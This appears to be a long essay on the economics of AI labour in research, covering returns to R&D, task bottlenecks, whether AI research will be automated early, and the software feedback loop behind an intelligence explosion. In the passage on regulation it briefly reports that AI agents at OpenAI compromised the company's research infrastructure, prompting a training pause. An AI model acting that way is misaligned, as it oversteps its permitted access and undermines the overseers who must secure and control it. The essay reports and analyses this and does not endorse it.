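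TFP has lately grown by about 0.8 percent a year. If research causes all of that growth, doubling the effort adds 0.8 points a year at first. If research causes only half, as Epoch AI estimates, it adds 0.4. The extra growth then fades as ideas get harder to find. The gain after t years, where g is the part of TFP growth that comes from research, is:

TFP relative to its old path = (2 − e^(−β × g × t))^(1/β)

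The half-life of this adjustment is ln 2 ÷ (β × g), which is 28 years if research causes all TFP growth and 56 years if it causes half.

| Time since the AI workers arrived | Output gain from production | Output gain from research, if research causes all TFP growth | Output gain from research, if research causes half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 years | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
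| 8 years | 3% | 5.5% | 3% |
| 28 years | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Long run | 3% | 25% | 25% |

After 4 to 8 years, extra AI labour raises output more in research than in production. Research takes 8 to 17 years to make up for the output lost in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the gain from research is worth as much as an immediate and permanent gain of 6 to 9 percent, which is still two or three times the gain from production.

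Several assumptions behind these numbers favour research. The example assumes that AI workers are equal to human workers in both laboratories and offices, and that the new researchers get enough equipment. If AI doubles the labour but the equipment stays the same, and labour counts for two-thirds of research effort, effort rises by only about 60 percent. The long-run gain is then 16 percent, and research overtakes production after 7 to 14 years.

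Duplicated effort would further delay the point at which research overtakes production. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. If doubling the effort multiplies the pace of discovery by only 1.4 (a λ of 0.5) and r stays at 0.32, research overtakes production after 10 to 19 years, or 16 to 32 years if equipment is also fixed.

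The example also assumes no delay between a discovery and its use. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, however, Fieldhouse and Mertens expect that the research spending authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, if Congress fully funds it, will raise US productivity within a few years, and by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. A delay of a few years would add about that many years to each of the figures above.

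Holding capital fixed understates both gains. If firms invest until capital has grown in proportion to output, the production gain rises to 5 percent and the long-run research gain to about 45 percent. The research case requires AI to keep research effort at twice what it would be without AI, so the number of AI researchers must grow along with the number of human researchers.

The four-to-eight-year figure is closer to a best case for research than to a central estimate. The long-run advantage of research is more certain than its timing. Even at Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.12, doubling the whole research effort eventually raises output by about 9 percent, three times the gain from production.

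### How reliable is the estimate of returns to research?

The long-run gain depends mostly on r, which economists know poorly. The working paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gave β as 3.4, and the published version gave 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a revised value of 2.4. With these values, r is between 0.29 and 0.42, and the gain from doubling research effort is between 22 and 33 percent. The value from Erdil and colleagues' reanalysis would give a gain of 19 percent.

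All of these estimates come from the same pattern, which is that research effort has grown faster than productivity. According to the working paper, the number of researchers needed to produce a given rate of growth has doubled about every 13 years. In the data that Erdil and colleagues use, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while US TFP grew by 1.41 percent. The simple ratio of TFP growth to research growth is 0.27.

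This division is informative only if the researchers caused the growth. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort helps to predict TFP and couldn't rule out that it has no effect (p = 0.13). Both series rose fairly smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 annual observations contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones. Anyone who uses an r of 0.32 is therefore relying more on the widely held prior belief that research affects productivity than on the US data.

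TFP growth also has other causes, which would bias the estimate upwards if they raised productivity while research effort was growing. Foreign research could bias it upwards too. But if firms increasingly label other spending as research, real research effort has grown more slowly than measured, and its true return is higher than estimated.

A newer criticism draws on work by Fort and her coauthors, as described by EIG, a US think tank. Fort's team separates the effect of a firm's own ideas on its growth from trends that affect all firms alike. They find that these common trends have been pulling growth down, and that researchers haven't necessarily become less efficient. So ideas may not be getting harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. But whatever is slowing all firms down would also limit how much they gain from AI researchers' ideas.

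A single value of r also hides large differences between fields. In the working paper, β is 0.2 for the density of computer chips and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. AI researchers would add more to growth in fields where ideas are still easy to find, if those fields matter enough to the economy.

### Research tasks that stay human

The 5 percent example assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. Benjamin Jones's model covers the more likely case, in which AI can do only some of a researcher's work. He treats research in any field as a set of tasks, each done by either a machine or a person. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

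How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how much better or cheaper than people it is at them, and how badly a slow task holds up the rest. For the last of these, Jones mostly uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the same value Korinek and colleagues use for tasks in the wider economy.

At this value, there is a simple limit on what even infinitely capable AI could achieve:

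maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of today's research budget that goes to tasks AI can't do)²

The share is squared because perfect AI both does its tasks instantly and frees the money that the laboratory used to spend on them for the remaining tasks. A third of research spending currently goes on machines and materials and two-thirds on people, which gives the following limits.

| Tasks that infinitely capable AI performs | Share of today's budget on other tasks | Maximum speed-up |
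| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of what people do now | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of what people do now | 1/3 | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90 percent of what people do now | 1/15 | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' work. If AI took over 60 percent, it would also have to make machines about a hundred times more productive, and if it took over 80 percent, about ten times. In this model, AI that can do a wider range of tasks is usually worth more than AI that is even better at a narrow range. If more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, Amodei's data centre full of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up, however clever the geniuses were.

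Automating a task barely speeds up research if machines do it only slightly more cheaply than people. In one of Jones's examples, machines take over every remaining human task at their current average productivity, and progress speeds up by only 2.25 times.

Jones supports his choice of elasticity with a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They estimated how well strong team members make up for weak ones in hundreds of fields of science and invention, and found severe bottlenecks in the typical field. He also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

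The study of teams is indirect evidence, because it measures how people substitute for each other rather than how AI substitutes for people. The limits are very sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.75, the middle of Growiec and colleagues' range for labour and equipment, the share in the formula would be raised to the fourth power instead of squared. This would raise the limit of 2.25 times to about 5, and the limit of 4 to 16. The evidence that bottlenecks exist is much stronger than the evidence for any particular limit.

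These are also only initial speed-ups, and growth later slows again if ideas get harder to find as technology improves, as in the 5 percent example. Faster progress in a few fields may also do little for the whole economy, because slow fields hold back total output just as slow tasks hold back a laboratory. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

A smaller speed-up could still matter. If research now adds 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, multiplying that contribution by 1.44 would at first add about 0.2 to 0.35 points more. Jones calculates that if TFP growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

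Tasks that only people can do would limit growth from deployment as well as from research. An AI system that can write a report but can't visit a building site can do only part of the work in construction, just as one that can't run an experiment can do only part of the work in a laboratory. Which channel these bottlenecks hold back more depends on which tasks AI can do.

### Who receives the gains

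The comparison so far covers gains to the whole economy, but firms decide where to use most AI systems, and they consider what they can earn. As with statins, much of the benefit of a discovery goes to rivals and customers. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated from many studies that the average private return to R&D is at least 14 percent a year. Clancy combines estimates for different parts of R&D into an average return to society of about 71 percent. Firms may therefore receive roughly a fifth to a third of the benefit, depending on whether the private return is closer to 14 percent or to Sveikauskas's 25 percent.

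A firm increases its research spending until the last dollar earns it about as much as a dollar spent elsewhere. An extra researcher can therefore be worth about the same to the employer as an extra office worker, but several times as much to society. If companies divide AI labour between research and other work as they divide human labour today, only about one AI worker in 20 will do research.

In the 5 percent example, that split would raise production labour and research labour by 5 percent each. Production would add about 3 percent to output at once, and research would eventually add about 1.6 percent. With this split, Epoch AI's elasticities are the right ones to compare, and deployment accounts for most of the gain. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that most AI systems will earn their revenue outside research. But for the same reason, firms will tend to do less research with AI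 than would be best for growth.

Firms can also gain more from research than society does. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, discuss research that duplicates other firms' work or mainly takes business from competitors. Such research can be profitable but add little to total output. The high average returns suggest that benefits to others usually outweigh these losses, though the average is a poor guide to any one industry.

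AI companies have unusually strong reasons to use AI in their own research. A company that finds a more efficient algorithm can keep it secret and use it immediately on all its chips. This lowers the cost of everything it sells, so the discovery is worth more to a company with more sales. The company can also use its own AI systems at cost rather than at the market price. Others still get some of the benefit when researchers change jobs or publish, and some of the company's gain comes from winning customers from rivals. An AI company may therefore put far more than a twentieth of its AI labour into research, even if its customers put in less. Whether that research would then lead to self-reinforcing progress depends on the returns to research in software, which could differ greatly from the economy-wide figure.

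Governments could also move AI labour towards research, since they already pay for research that firms find unprofitable. Giving universities and public laboratories large AI budgets would bring the amount of AI labour used for research closer to what its returns to society justify.

### Value that output leaves out

All these comparisons measure success by output, which is a poor measure of what some research achieves. Suppose a new drug gives 100,000 retired people an extra year of good health, and each would value that year at $100,000. The benefit is $10 billion. If a course of treatment costs $500, the drug adds at most $50 million to measured output, less than a modest improvement in office software would add. It might even reduce measured output if it replaces expensive hospital care.

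Benjamin Jones avoids the problem by letting the goal of research be anything measurable, including longer life or national security. His model also gives a reason for caution about how much progress against one disease would add to life expectancy. People depend on many organs, and someone who survives cancer may die soon afterwards of heart disease or dementia.

Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary automation to be the main way AI raises output and also the main way it speeds up medical and technological progress, even after AI can do all of a researcher's job. They argue that research depends on a great deal of work outside the laboratory, such as building the infrastructure for experiments. A richer and more automated economy could afford more clinics, instruments and trials.

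This is plausible for some fields. Running a large clinical trial takes nurses, clinics and drug factories, and a cure has to be delivered before it can save anyone. But Epoch AI's only evidence is the small share of economic growth that comes from research, and research could account for a very different share of improvements in health. Automated factories could make existing drugs almost free without producing a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as research. An AI system that runs a drug company's trial is doing formal research, while one that builds the clinic isn't, and a faster cure might need both.

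National accounts record roughly what a government spends on a weapon, but leave out the advantage it gives over an opponent. A country that discovers how to disable a rival's air defences may gain a great deal of power with no visible effect on growth. Governments that fear falling behind could therefore put scarce AI labour into weapons, cybersecurity and chip design, even if that labour would add more to output elsewhere.

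Epoch AI's essay doesn't discuss military power, but its argument partly applies there. Wars consume huge quantities of ordinary goods, and a country that can build a million drones may defeat one with a better design but few factories. Much of the military value of research is also relative, since one country's gain in security is often another's loss. That value could strongly influence where governments use AI first, but it doesn't add up across countries as the value of a cure or a cheaper source of energy does.

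## Will research be automated before other work?

AI will learn some kinds of work years before others, and its first contribution to growth will probably come from whichever it can do first, research or ordinary work. In a 2025 essay, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. They reject the view that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

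Most of their evidence for this order concerns laboratory science. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so the answer could be different there.

### What researchers do all day

Epoch AI's essay starts from the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks each involves. Erdil and Barnett guessed which of the 14 a system could do by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They chose six, including writing papers, applying for grants and teaching physicians. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and handling toxic materials safely.

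They stress that only one of the five most important tasks is among the six reasoning tasks. But the importance scores of the 14 tasks range only from 60 to 92. If tasks are weighted by their scores, the six reasoning tasks make up 40 percent of the job, compared with 43 percent if all tasks count equally.

Erdil and Barnett then asked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they require only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. They concluded that a large part of research involves handling physical things or managing complicated work over a long time.

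They therefore predict that companies will have automated much of the routine work by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job. To do that job, AI would have to operate unfamiliar software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a long project on course and run experiments on real equipment. Many routine jobs need only some of these abilities, so companies can automate them with less capable systems.

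Neither set of labels is strong evidence. Many of the task descriptions are broad enough to support either answer. Erdil and Barnett decided that reasoning alone isn't enough to plan and direct studies of disease, although much of the planning is reasoning, but that it is enough to standardise drug dosages, although someone has to test the doses. A yes-or-no label also can't record that AI could do most of a task while a person does the rest. GPT-4.5 judged the tasks from their descriptions, without attempting any.

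A bigger problem is that Erdil and Barnett didn't label any ordinary occupations for comparison. They name retail work as a more common job that AI might take over sooner, but retail also includes physical tasks, such as stocking shelves. If half the tasks in the whole economy need a person on site, then knowing that half of research tasks do doesn't help us predict whether research will be automated before other work.

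The prediction also uses a stricter standard for research, because it compares the full automation of research with the automation of a large share of other jobs. The last few tasks in almost any occupation will probably be hard to automate, so AI could do most of the work in a research field, and greatly speed up progress there, well before it could do all the work.

### Reasons to expect AI research to come early

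The best reason to expect AI research to be automated early is that it needs little physical work. An AI agent can write the code for an experiment, start it, read the results and plan the next one without touching anything. Some tasks, such as replacing broken hardware in a data centre, are physical, but they take up little of a researcher's day. This argument doesn't apply to laboratory science, where people or robots still have to handle the samples. It also gives no reason to expect AI research to be automated before bookkeeping, customer service or any other job that people can do from home.

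Mathematics, like AI research, needs no laboratory, and Erdil and Barnett themselves count proving theorems as abstract reasoning. So AI could automate much of mathematics and AI research early and still automate medicine late.

AI research is also lightly regulated. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to approve a treatment even if an AI chose it correctly, but an AI company can usually let an agent design its next experiment without asking anyone. Companies sometimes impose limits on themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments, and the computing power assigned to Astra experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers shifted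 most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

Research tolerates failed attempts better than many jobs do. If an AI system proposes ten ideas and nine are bad, researchers can discard the nine and still gain a lot from the tenth, but a surgeon with that success rate wouldn't keep working. This should make brilliant but unreliable AI useful in research before it is useful in jobs where every mistake is serious. However, the argument applies mainly to ideas that researchers can test with little time and money. OpenAI points out that an improvement to a model must pass through many steps, from design and evaluation to the main training run, and that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. In medicine, a failed idea can waste an entire clinical trial.

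High pay gives companies another reason to automate AI research early. If the first capable agents are expensive to run, companies will use them where human labour costs most. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth, which few office jobs would justify.

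But developers also care about how many people do a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying these figures gives total pay of about $226 billion for software engineers and $25 billion for writers. Most software engineering is ordinary work by the definition used here, but its large market helps pay for coding agents that AI researchers can also use. Erdil and Barnett's own principle, that companies should automate the work the economy spends the most on, therefore helps explain why AI research might be automated early.

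Finally, AI companies know AI research better than any other job. They can train agents on years of their own code and experiments, and a researcher who finds a fault in an agent may work near someone who can fix it. This is probably the weakest of the five reasons, because familiarity helps a company build agents but doesn't make the hardest parts of research easier. A company could also easily overestimate how soon it will automate the work it finds most interesting.

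### How much AI research AI already does

O\*NET isn't detailed enough to test these arguments. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

Another team at Epoch AI therefore made a more detailed list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It sorts more than sixty tasks into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building them, running them, analysing the results and communicating them. The team tried to split any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times, then rated how far current AI automates each task.

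| Level | What AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
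| 5 | Completes the task with little or no human involvement |

The team calls its ratings subjective and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, an AI system may never need to write a memo summarising its findings if it can share them with other systems in a different way.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adopted the scale to rate the company's own research. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" (works at level 4 on) 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, more than 90 percent of the work had reached at least level 3 by August, but Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

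The company reported all of these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure how AI takes part in the work, not how much it adds to progress. Someone still has to supervise the 26 percent, and the remaining work may include the most important decisions. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months would be hard to explain by generous ratings alone, unless the ratings became more generous over that time.

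METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and studies their effects, has since examined Anthropic's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November, after Anthropic had used its right to redact confidential information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

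On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This makes it less likely that Anthropic has simply exaggerated how far automation has gone, though outsiders can't check METR's judgement against most of the evidence.

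OpenAI claims that by September 2026 it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's own measurements support this claim. They also show that in the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

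OpenAI also counted how long its agents ran. Before June, they ran for fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. An hour of agent running time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's work, so these figures don't measure AI's share of the research.

When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six groups, high-level planning made up a very small share. This alone is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide which systems to scale up.

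AI has become much better at carrying out research that people have already planned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve. But reproducing a paper is much easier than doing the original research, because someone has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

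Human judgement has become a bottleneck even in routine work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Amdahl's law describes this kind of bottleneck in computing, and Benjamin Jones describes it in research. If people must read everything an agent writes, an agent that writes ten times as much won't make research ten times as fast.

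### How much researchers gain

AI can take part in almost all of a researcher's work without making the researcher much more productive. METR (2026) tried to measure the gain by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. They included software engineers, academics, other researchers and company founders.

METR asked survey respondents separately about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The task has become about forty times faster. But if the display matters little to the project, and the researcher would never have spent a week on it, the work as a whole has gained little value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

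Even the figures for value may be too high. In METR's study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. The new survey's sample wasn't random, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR also looked closely at seven people whose answers to at least two value questions implied a gain of tenfold or more. It could find public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study.

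Other methods have their own biases. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate how much time AI had saved seven of its technical staff in January. On tasks where they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most.

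Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing when developers may use AI. But METR (2026) found that developers had become reluctant to take part, even at $50 an hour, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate was probably too low.

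These studies suggest a modest gain for technical workers in early 2026, probably well below the threefold speedup people reported. They are weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, whose staff may have better tools and more computing power. The companies' own surveys don't make up for this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

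According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, almost all the evidence on the automation of AI research comes from patchy information that companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would be more useful than another set of test scores. One is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If agents were replacing researchers, companies would probably spend more of their budgets on computing and less on pay. But the share would also rise if a company just bought chips for larger experiments.

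### How AI does in ordinary remote jobs

In tests, AI is close to matching people in many office jobs. OpenAI's GDPval is a test based on real tasks from a wide range of US occupations, built with help from hundreds of experts. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's effects on the economy were still small.

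To find out why, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI systems three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

First, he asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the model's predictions were badly wrong and some features were missing. He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data he supplied. After giving it about forty comments over two rounds, he still thought it would be easier to start again.

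The most routine task went worst. He asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, part of a publishing job that usually takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, moved the main text but left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest.

This is only one person's experience, and newer systems would probably do better. But it shows that AI can learn skills in a different order than people would expect. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox, because AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on AI learning routine jobs before more demanding ones, but AI could write complicated software before it could reliably copy footnotes.

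AI systems were much better at writing code than at using ordinary software. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI reports that time horizons on tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. A system that could complete a five-hour programming task might manage only three to eight minutes of work with a mouse. Both kinds of time horizon were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, clicking through software was about three years behind programming.

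AI's weakness at using ordinary software has probably delayed the automation of ordinary office work more than that of AI research. Office workers often have to move information between programs built for people, while AI researchers can do most of their work through code. Erdil and Barnett were right that this was a weakness, but they listed the use of ordinary software among the skills AI would need to automate research, and advised AI companies to concentrate on it.

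Coding agents may gradually avoid this weakness by working with an office's data directly instead of through programs built for people. Some routine jobs already look exposed. Anthropic estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, accounting for its success rate and the importance of each task. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, much as it does in programming tests. These are the company's own estimates, and they use a different scale from its research index, so we can't tell from them whether data entry or AI research is closer to full automation.

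### What has become of the prediction

Erdil and Barnett were right that fully automating research would take much more than good reasoning. By August 2026, better reasoning alone had not produced an independent AI researcher. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work but did none of it without people, and OpenAI's agents still relied on researchers to choose the questions.

Their account of the early stages has been less accurate. They expected AI to take over a large fraction of conventional jobs before it greatly accelerated science, but AI research is one of the areas where AI does the most. The best comparison is between teams at a single company, because they have access to much the same technology. According to OpenAI, the use of coding agents has grown faster among its researchers than among its other teams. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since coding agents suit people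 who write code, but that is also one reason AI research was likely to change early.

Software engineering makes it harder to tell whether research is being automated before other work. AI may have changed programming more than any other large profession, and most programmers do ordinary work rather than research. If programming counts as ordinary work, one could say that ordinary work and AI research are changing together because they need many of the same skills. That describes the evidence better than either "science first" or "ordinary jobs first".

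The central prediction is that AI will automate a large share of all jobs before it can do all of research. Nobody can judge this yet because neither has happened. A fair test would rate research and ordinary occupations on the same scale, task by task, over several years. It would also have to separate what AI can do from what employers use it for, since a company may take years to reorganise its work around a system that could already do much of it.

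The prediction still looks strongest for laboratory science. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover only AI research, so they don't measure how much laboratory work AI can do. An AI system can already help a medical scientist write a grant application or analyse data, but it can't yet do most of the tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought would need more than reasoning. Robots good enough to prepare tissue samples and run unfamiliar equipment could probably also do a good deal of factory and warehouse work, so in these fields AI may well automate many ordinary jobs before it automates the scientists' jobs.

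## Can automating AI research alone speed up the economy?

AI may take over AI research while much of the economy still depends on people. Automating AI research would speed up economic growth on its own only if the research kept accelerating with few or no extra chips, and the better AI it produced was useful for a lot of other work.

### The software feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has AI systems that can do everything its researchers do, and a fixed number of chips to run them on. One of the systems finds an algorithm that lets the chips run twice as many copies. The company now has twice as many AI researchers, which should bring the next discovery sooner. But it has also used up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one will take more work. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each discovery requires.

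A weak form of this loop already exists. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent (Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

Charles Jones's equation for the growth of technology can describe the loop if A stands for the efficiency of AI software:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

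Since AI does all the research, research effort S equals the stock of chips, K, times the amount of research each chip can support, A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this step. Replacing S with K × A gives:

growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

Neither c nor K changes, so the exponent λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises as the software improves. It rises if λ is larger than β. Since the returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β, this means r must be greater than one. In other words, doubling the total research ever done must more than double the software's efficiency.

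The equation also implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

| Returns to software research (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 16 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
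| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 3 months |

An r of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from an r of 1.2 during the first two doublings, even though progress fizzles out at 0.8 and keeps accelerating at 1.2.

When r is above one, the doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time. In reality, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, r must eventually fall below one as software approaches its limits. Ord adds that however large each improvement is, growth can't be hyperbolic unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. Training a model from scratch currently takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat these long training runs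 as a possible bottleneck but think AI companies may find ways around them.

The equation also leaves out improvements in the AI's intelligence, which would help the loop. It describes a company running more copies of the same system, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make each copy more intelligent.

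### Returns to software research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The last column gives the simple ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research inputs.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Simple ratio of growth rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
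| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |

(The range for chess is a 95 percent interval calculated from the standard error. The others are 90 percent intervals.)

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements, up to 2024, of the strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted these into efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day to see whether proposed changes improved the engine. These data show a statistically significant link between research input and progress (p = 0.004), unlike the data on the whole US economy.

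But a test of a chess engine is an experiment that uses computing power, so the estimate of 0.83 reflects what happens when developers run more experiments. We can learn very little from it about what would happen if many more researchers had to share the same computers.

The other four estimates are much weaker. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for total progress over a period of 4 to 21 years, and they measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. They started with a very wide range of values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single figure to narrow it. The high estimate for SAT solvers depends on a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They combined this with the usual assumption that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

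Eth and Davidson argue from evidence of this kind that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues report Eth and Davidson's range for r as 0.5 to 2, after an allowance for the computing power that experiments need. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the range as 1 to 4, probably before that allowance. In a related paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They raise the estimate because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, then lower it for limited computing power and other obstacles.

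Davidson and colleagues conclude that the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress by itself if nobody deliberately slows it down. They call their work a rough research note, and much of their evidence is the estimates in the table. Epoch AI used the same estimates and also found a runaway loop about as likely as not, but only if researchers' effort is the sole input to software research.

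Erdil and Barnett doubt that this condition holds. In AI, the computing power available for experiments and the efficiency of the software have each been growing three- to fourfold a year. Every estimate that divides progress in AI by the growth in researchers attributes the extra chips' contribution to the researchers. If the chips account for half the progress, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 for researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

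### The computing-power bottleneck

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, they will have more ideas than they can test. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

Economists usually model two such inputs with the following formula. K is computing power, L is research labour, s is computing power's share of research costs today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both inputs start at 1, so research output does too.

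research output = [s × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Epoch AI uses an elasticity of 0.7, which makes the inner exponent −0.43. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.43) shrinks to zero and the second term disappears. K is still 1, so research output approaches s^(−2.33). If computing power and labour each account for half of research costs, this limit is 2^2.33, so unlimited research labour would raise research output at most about fivefold. Most of the gain comes early, with ten times as much labour raising output 2.4 times and a hundred times as much raising it 3.7 times.

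The limit depends on the cost shares and even more on the elasticity.

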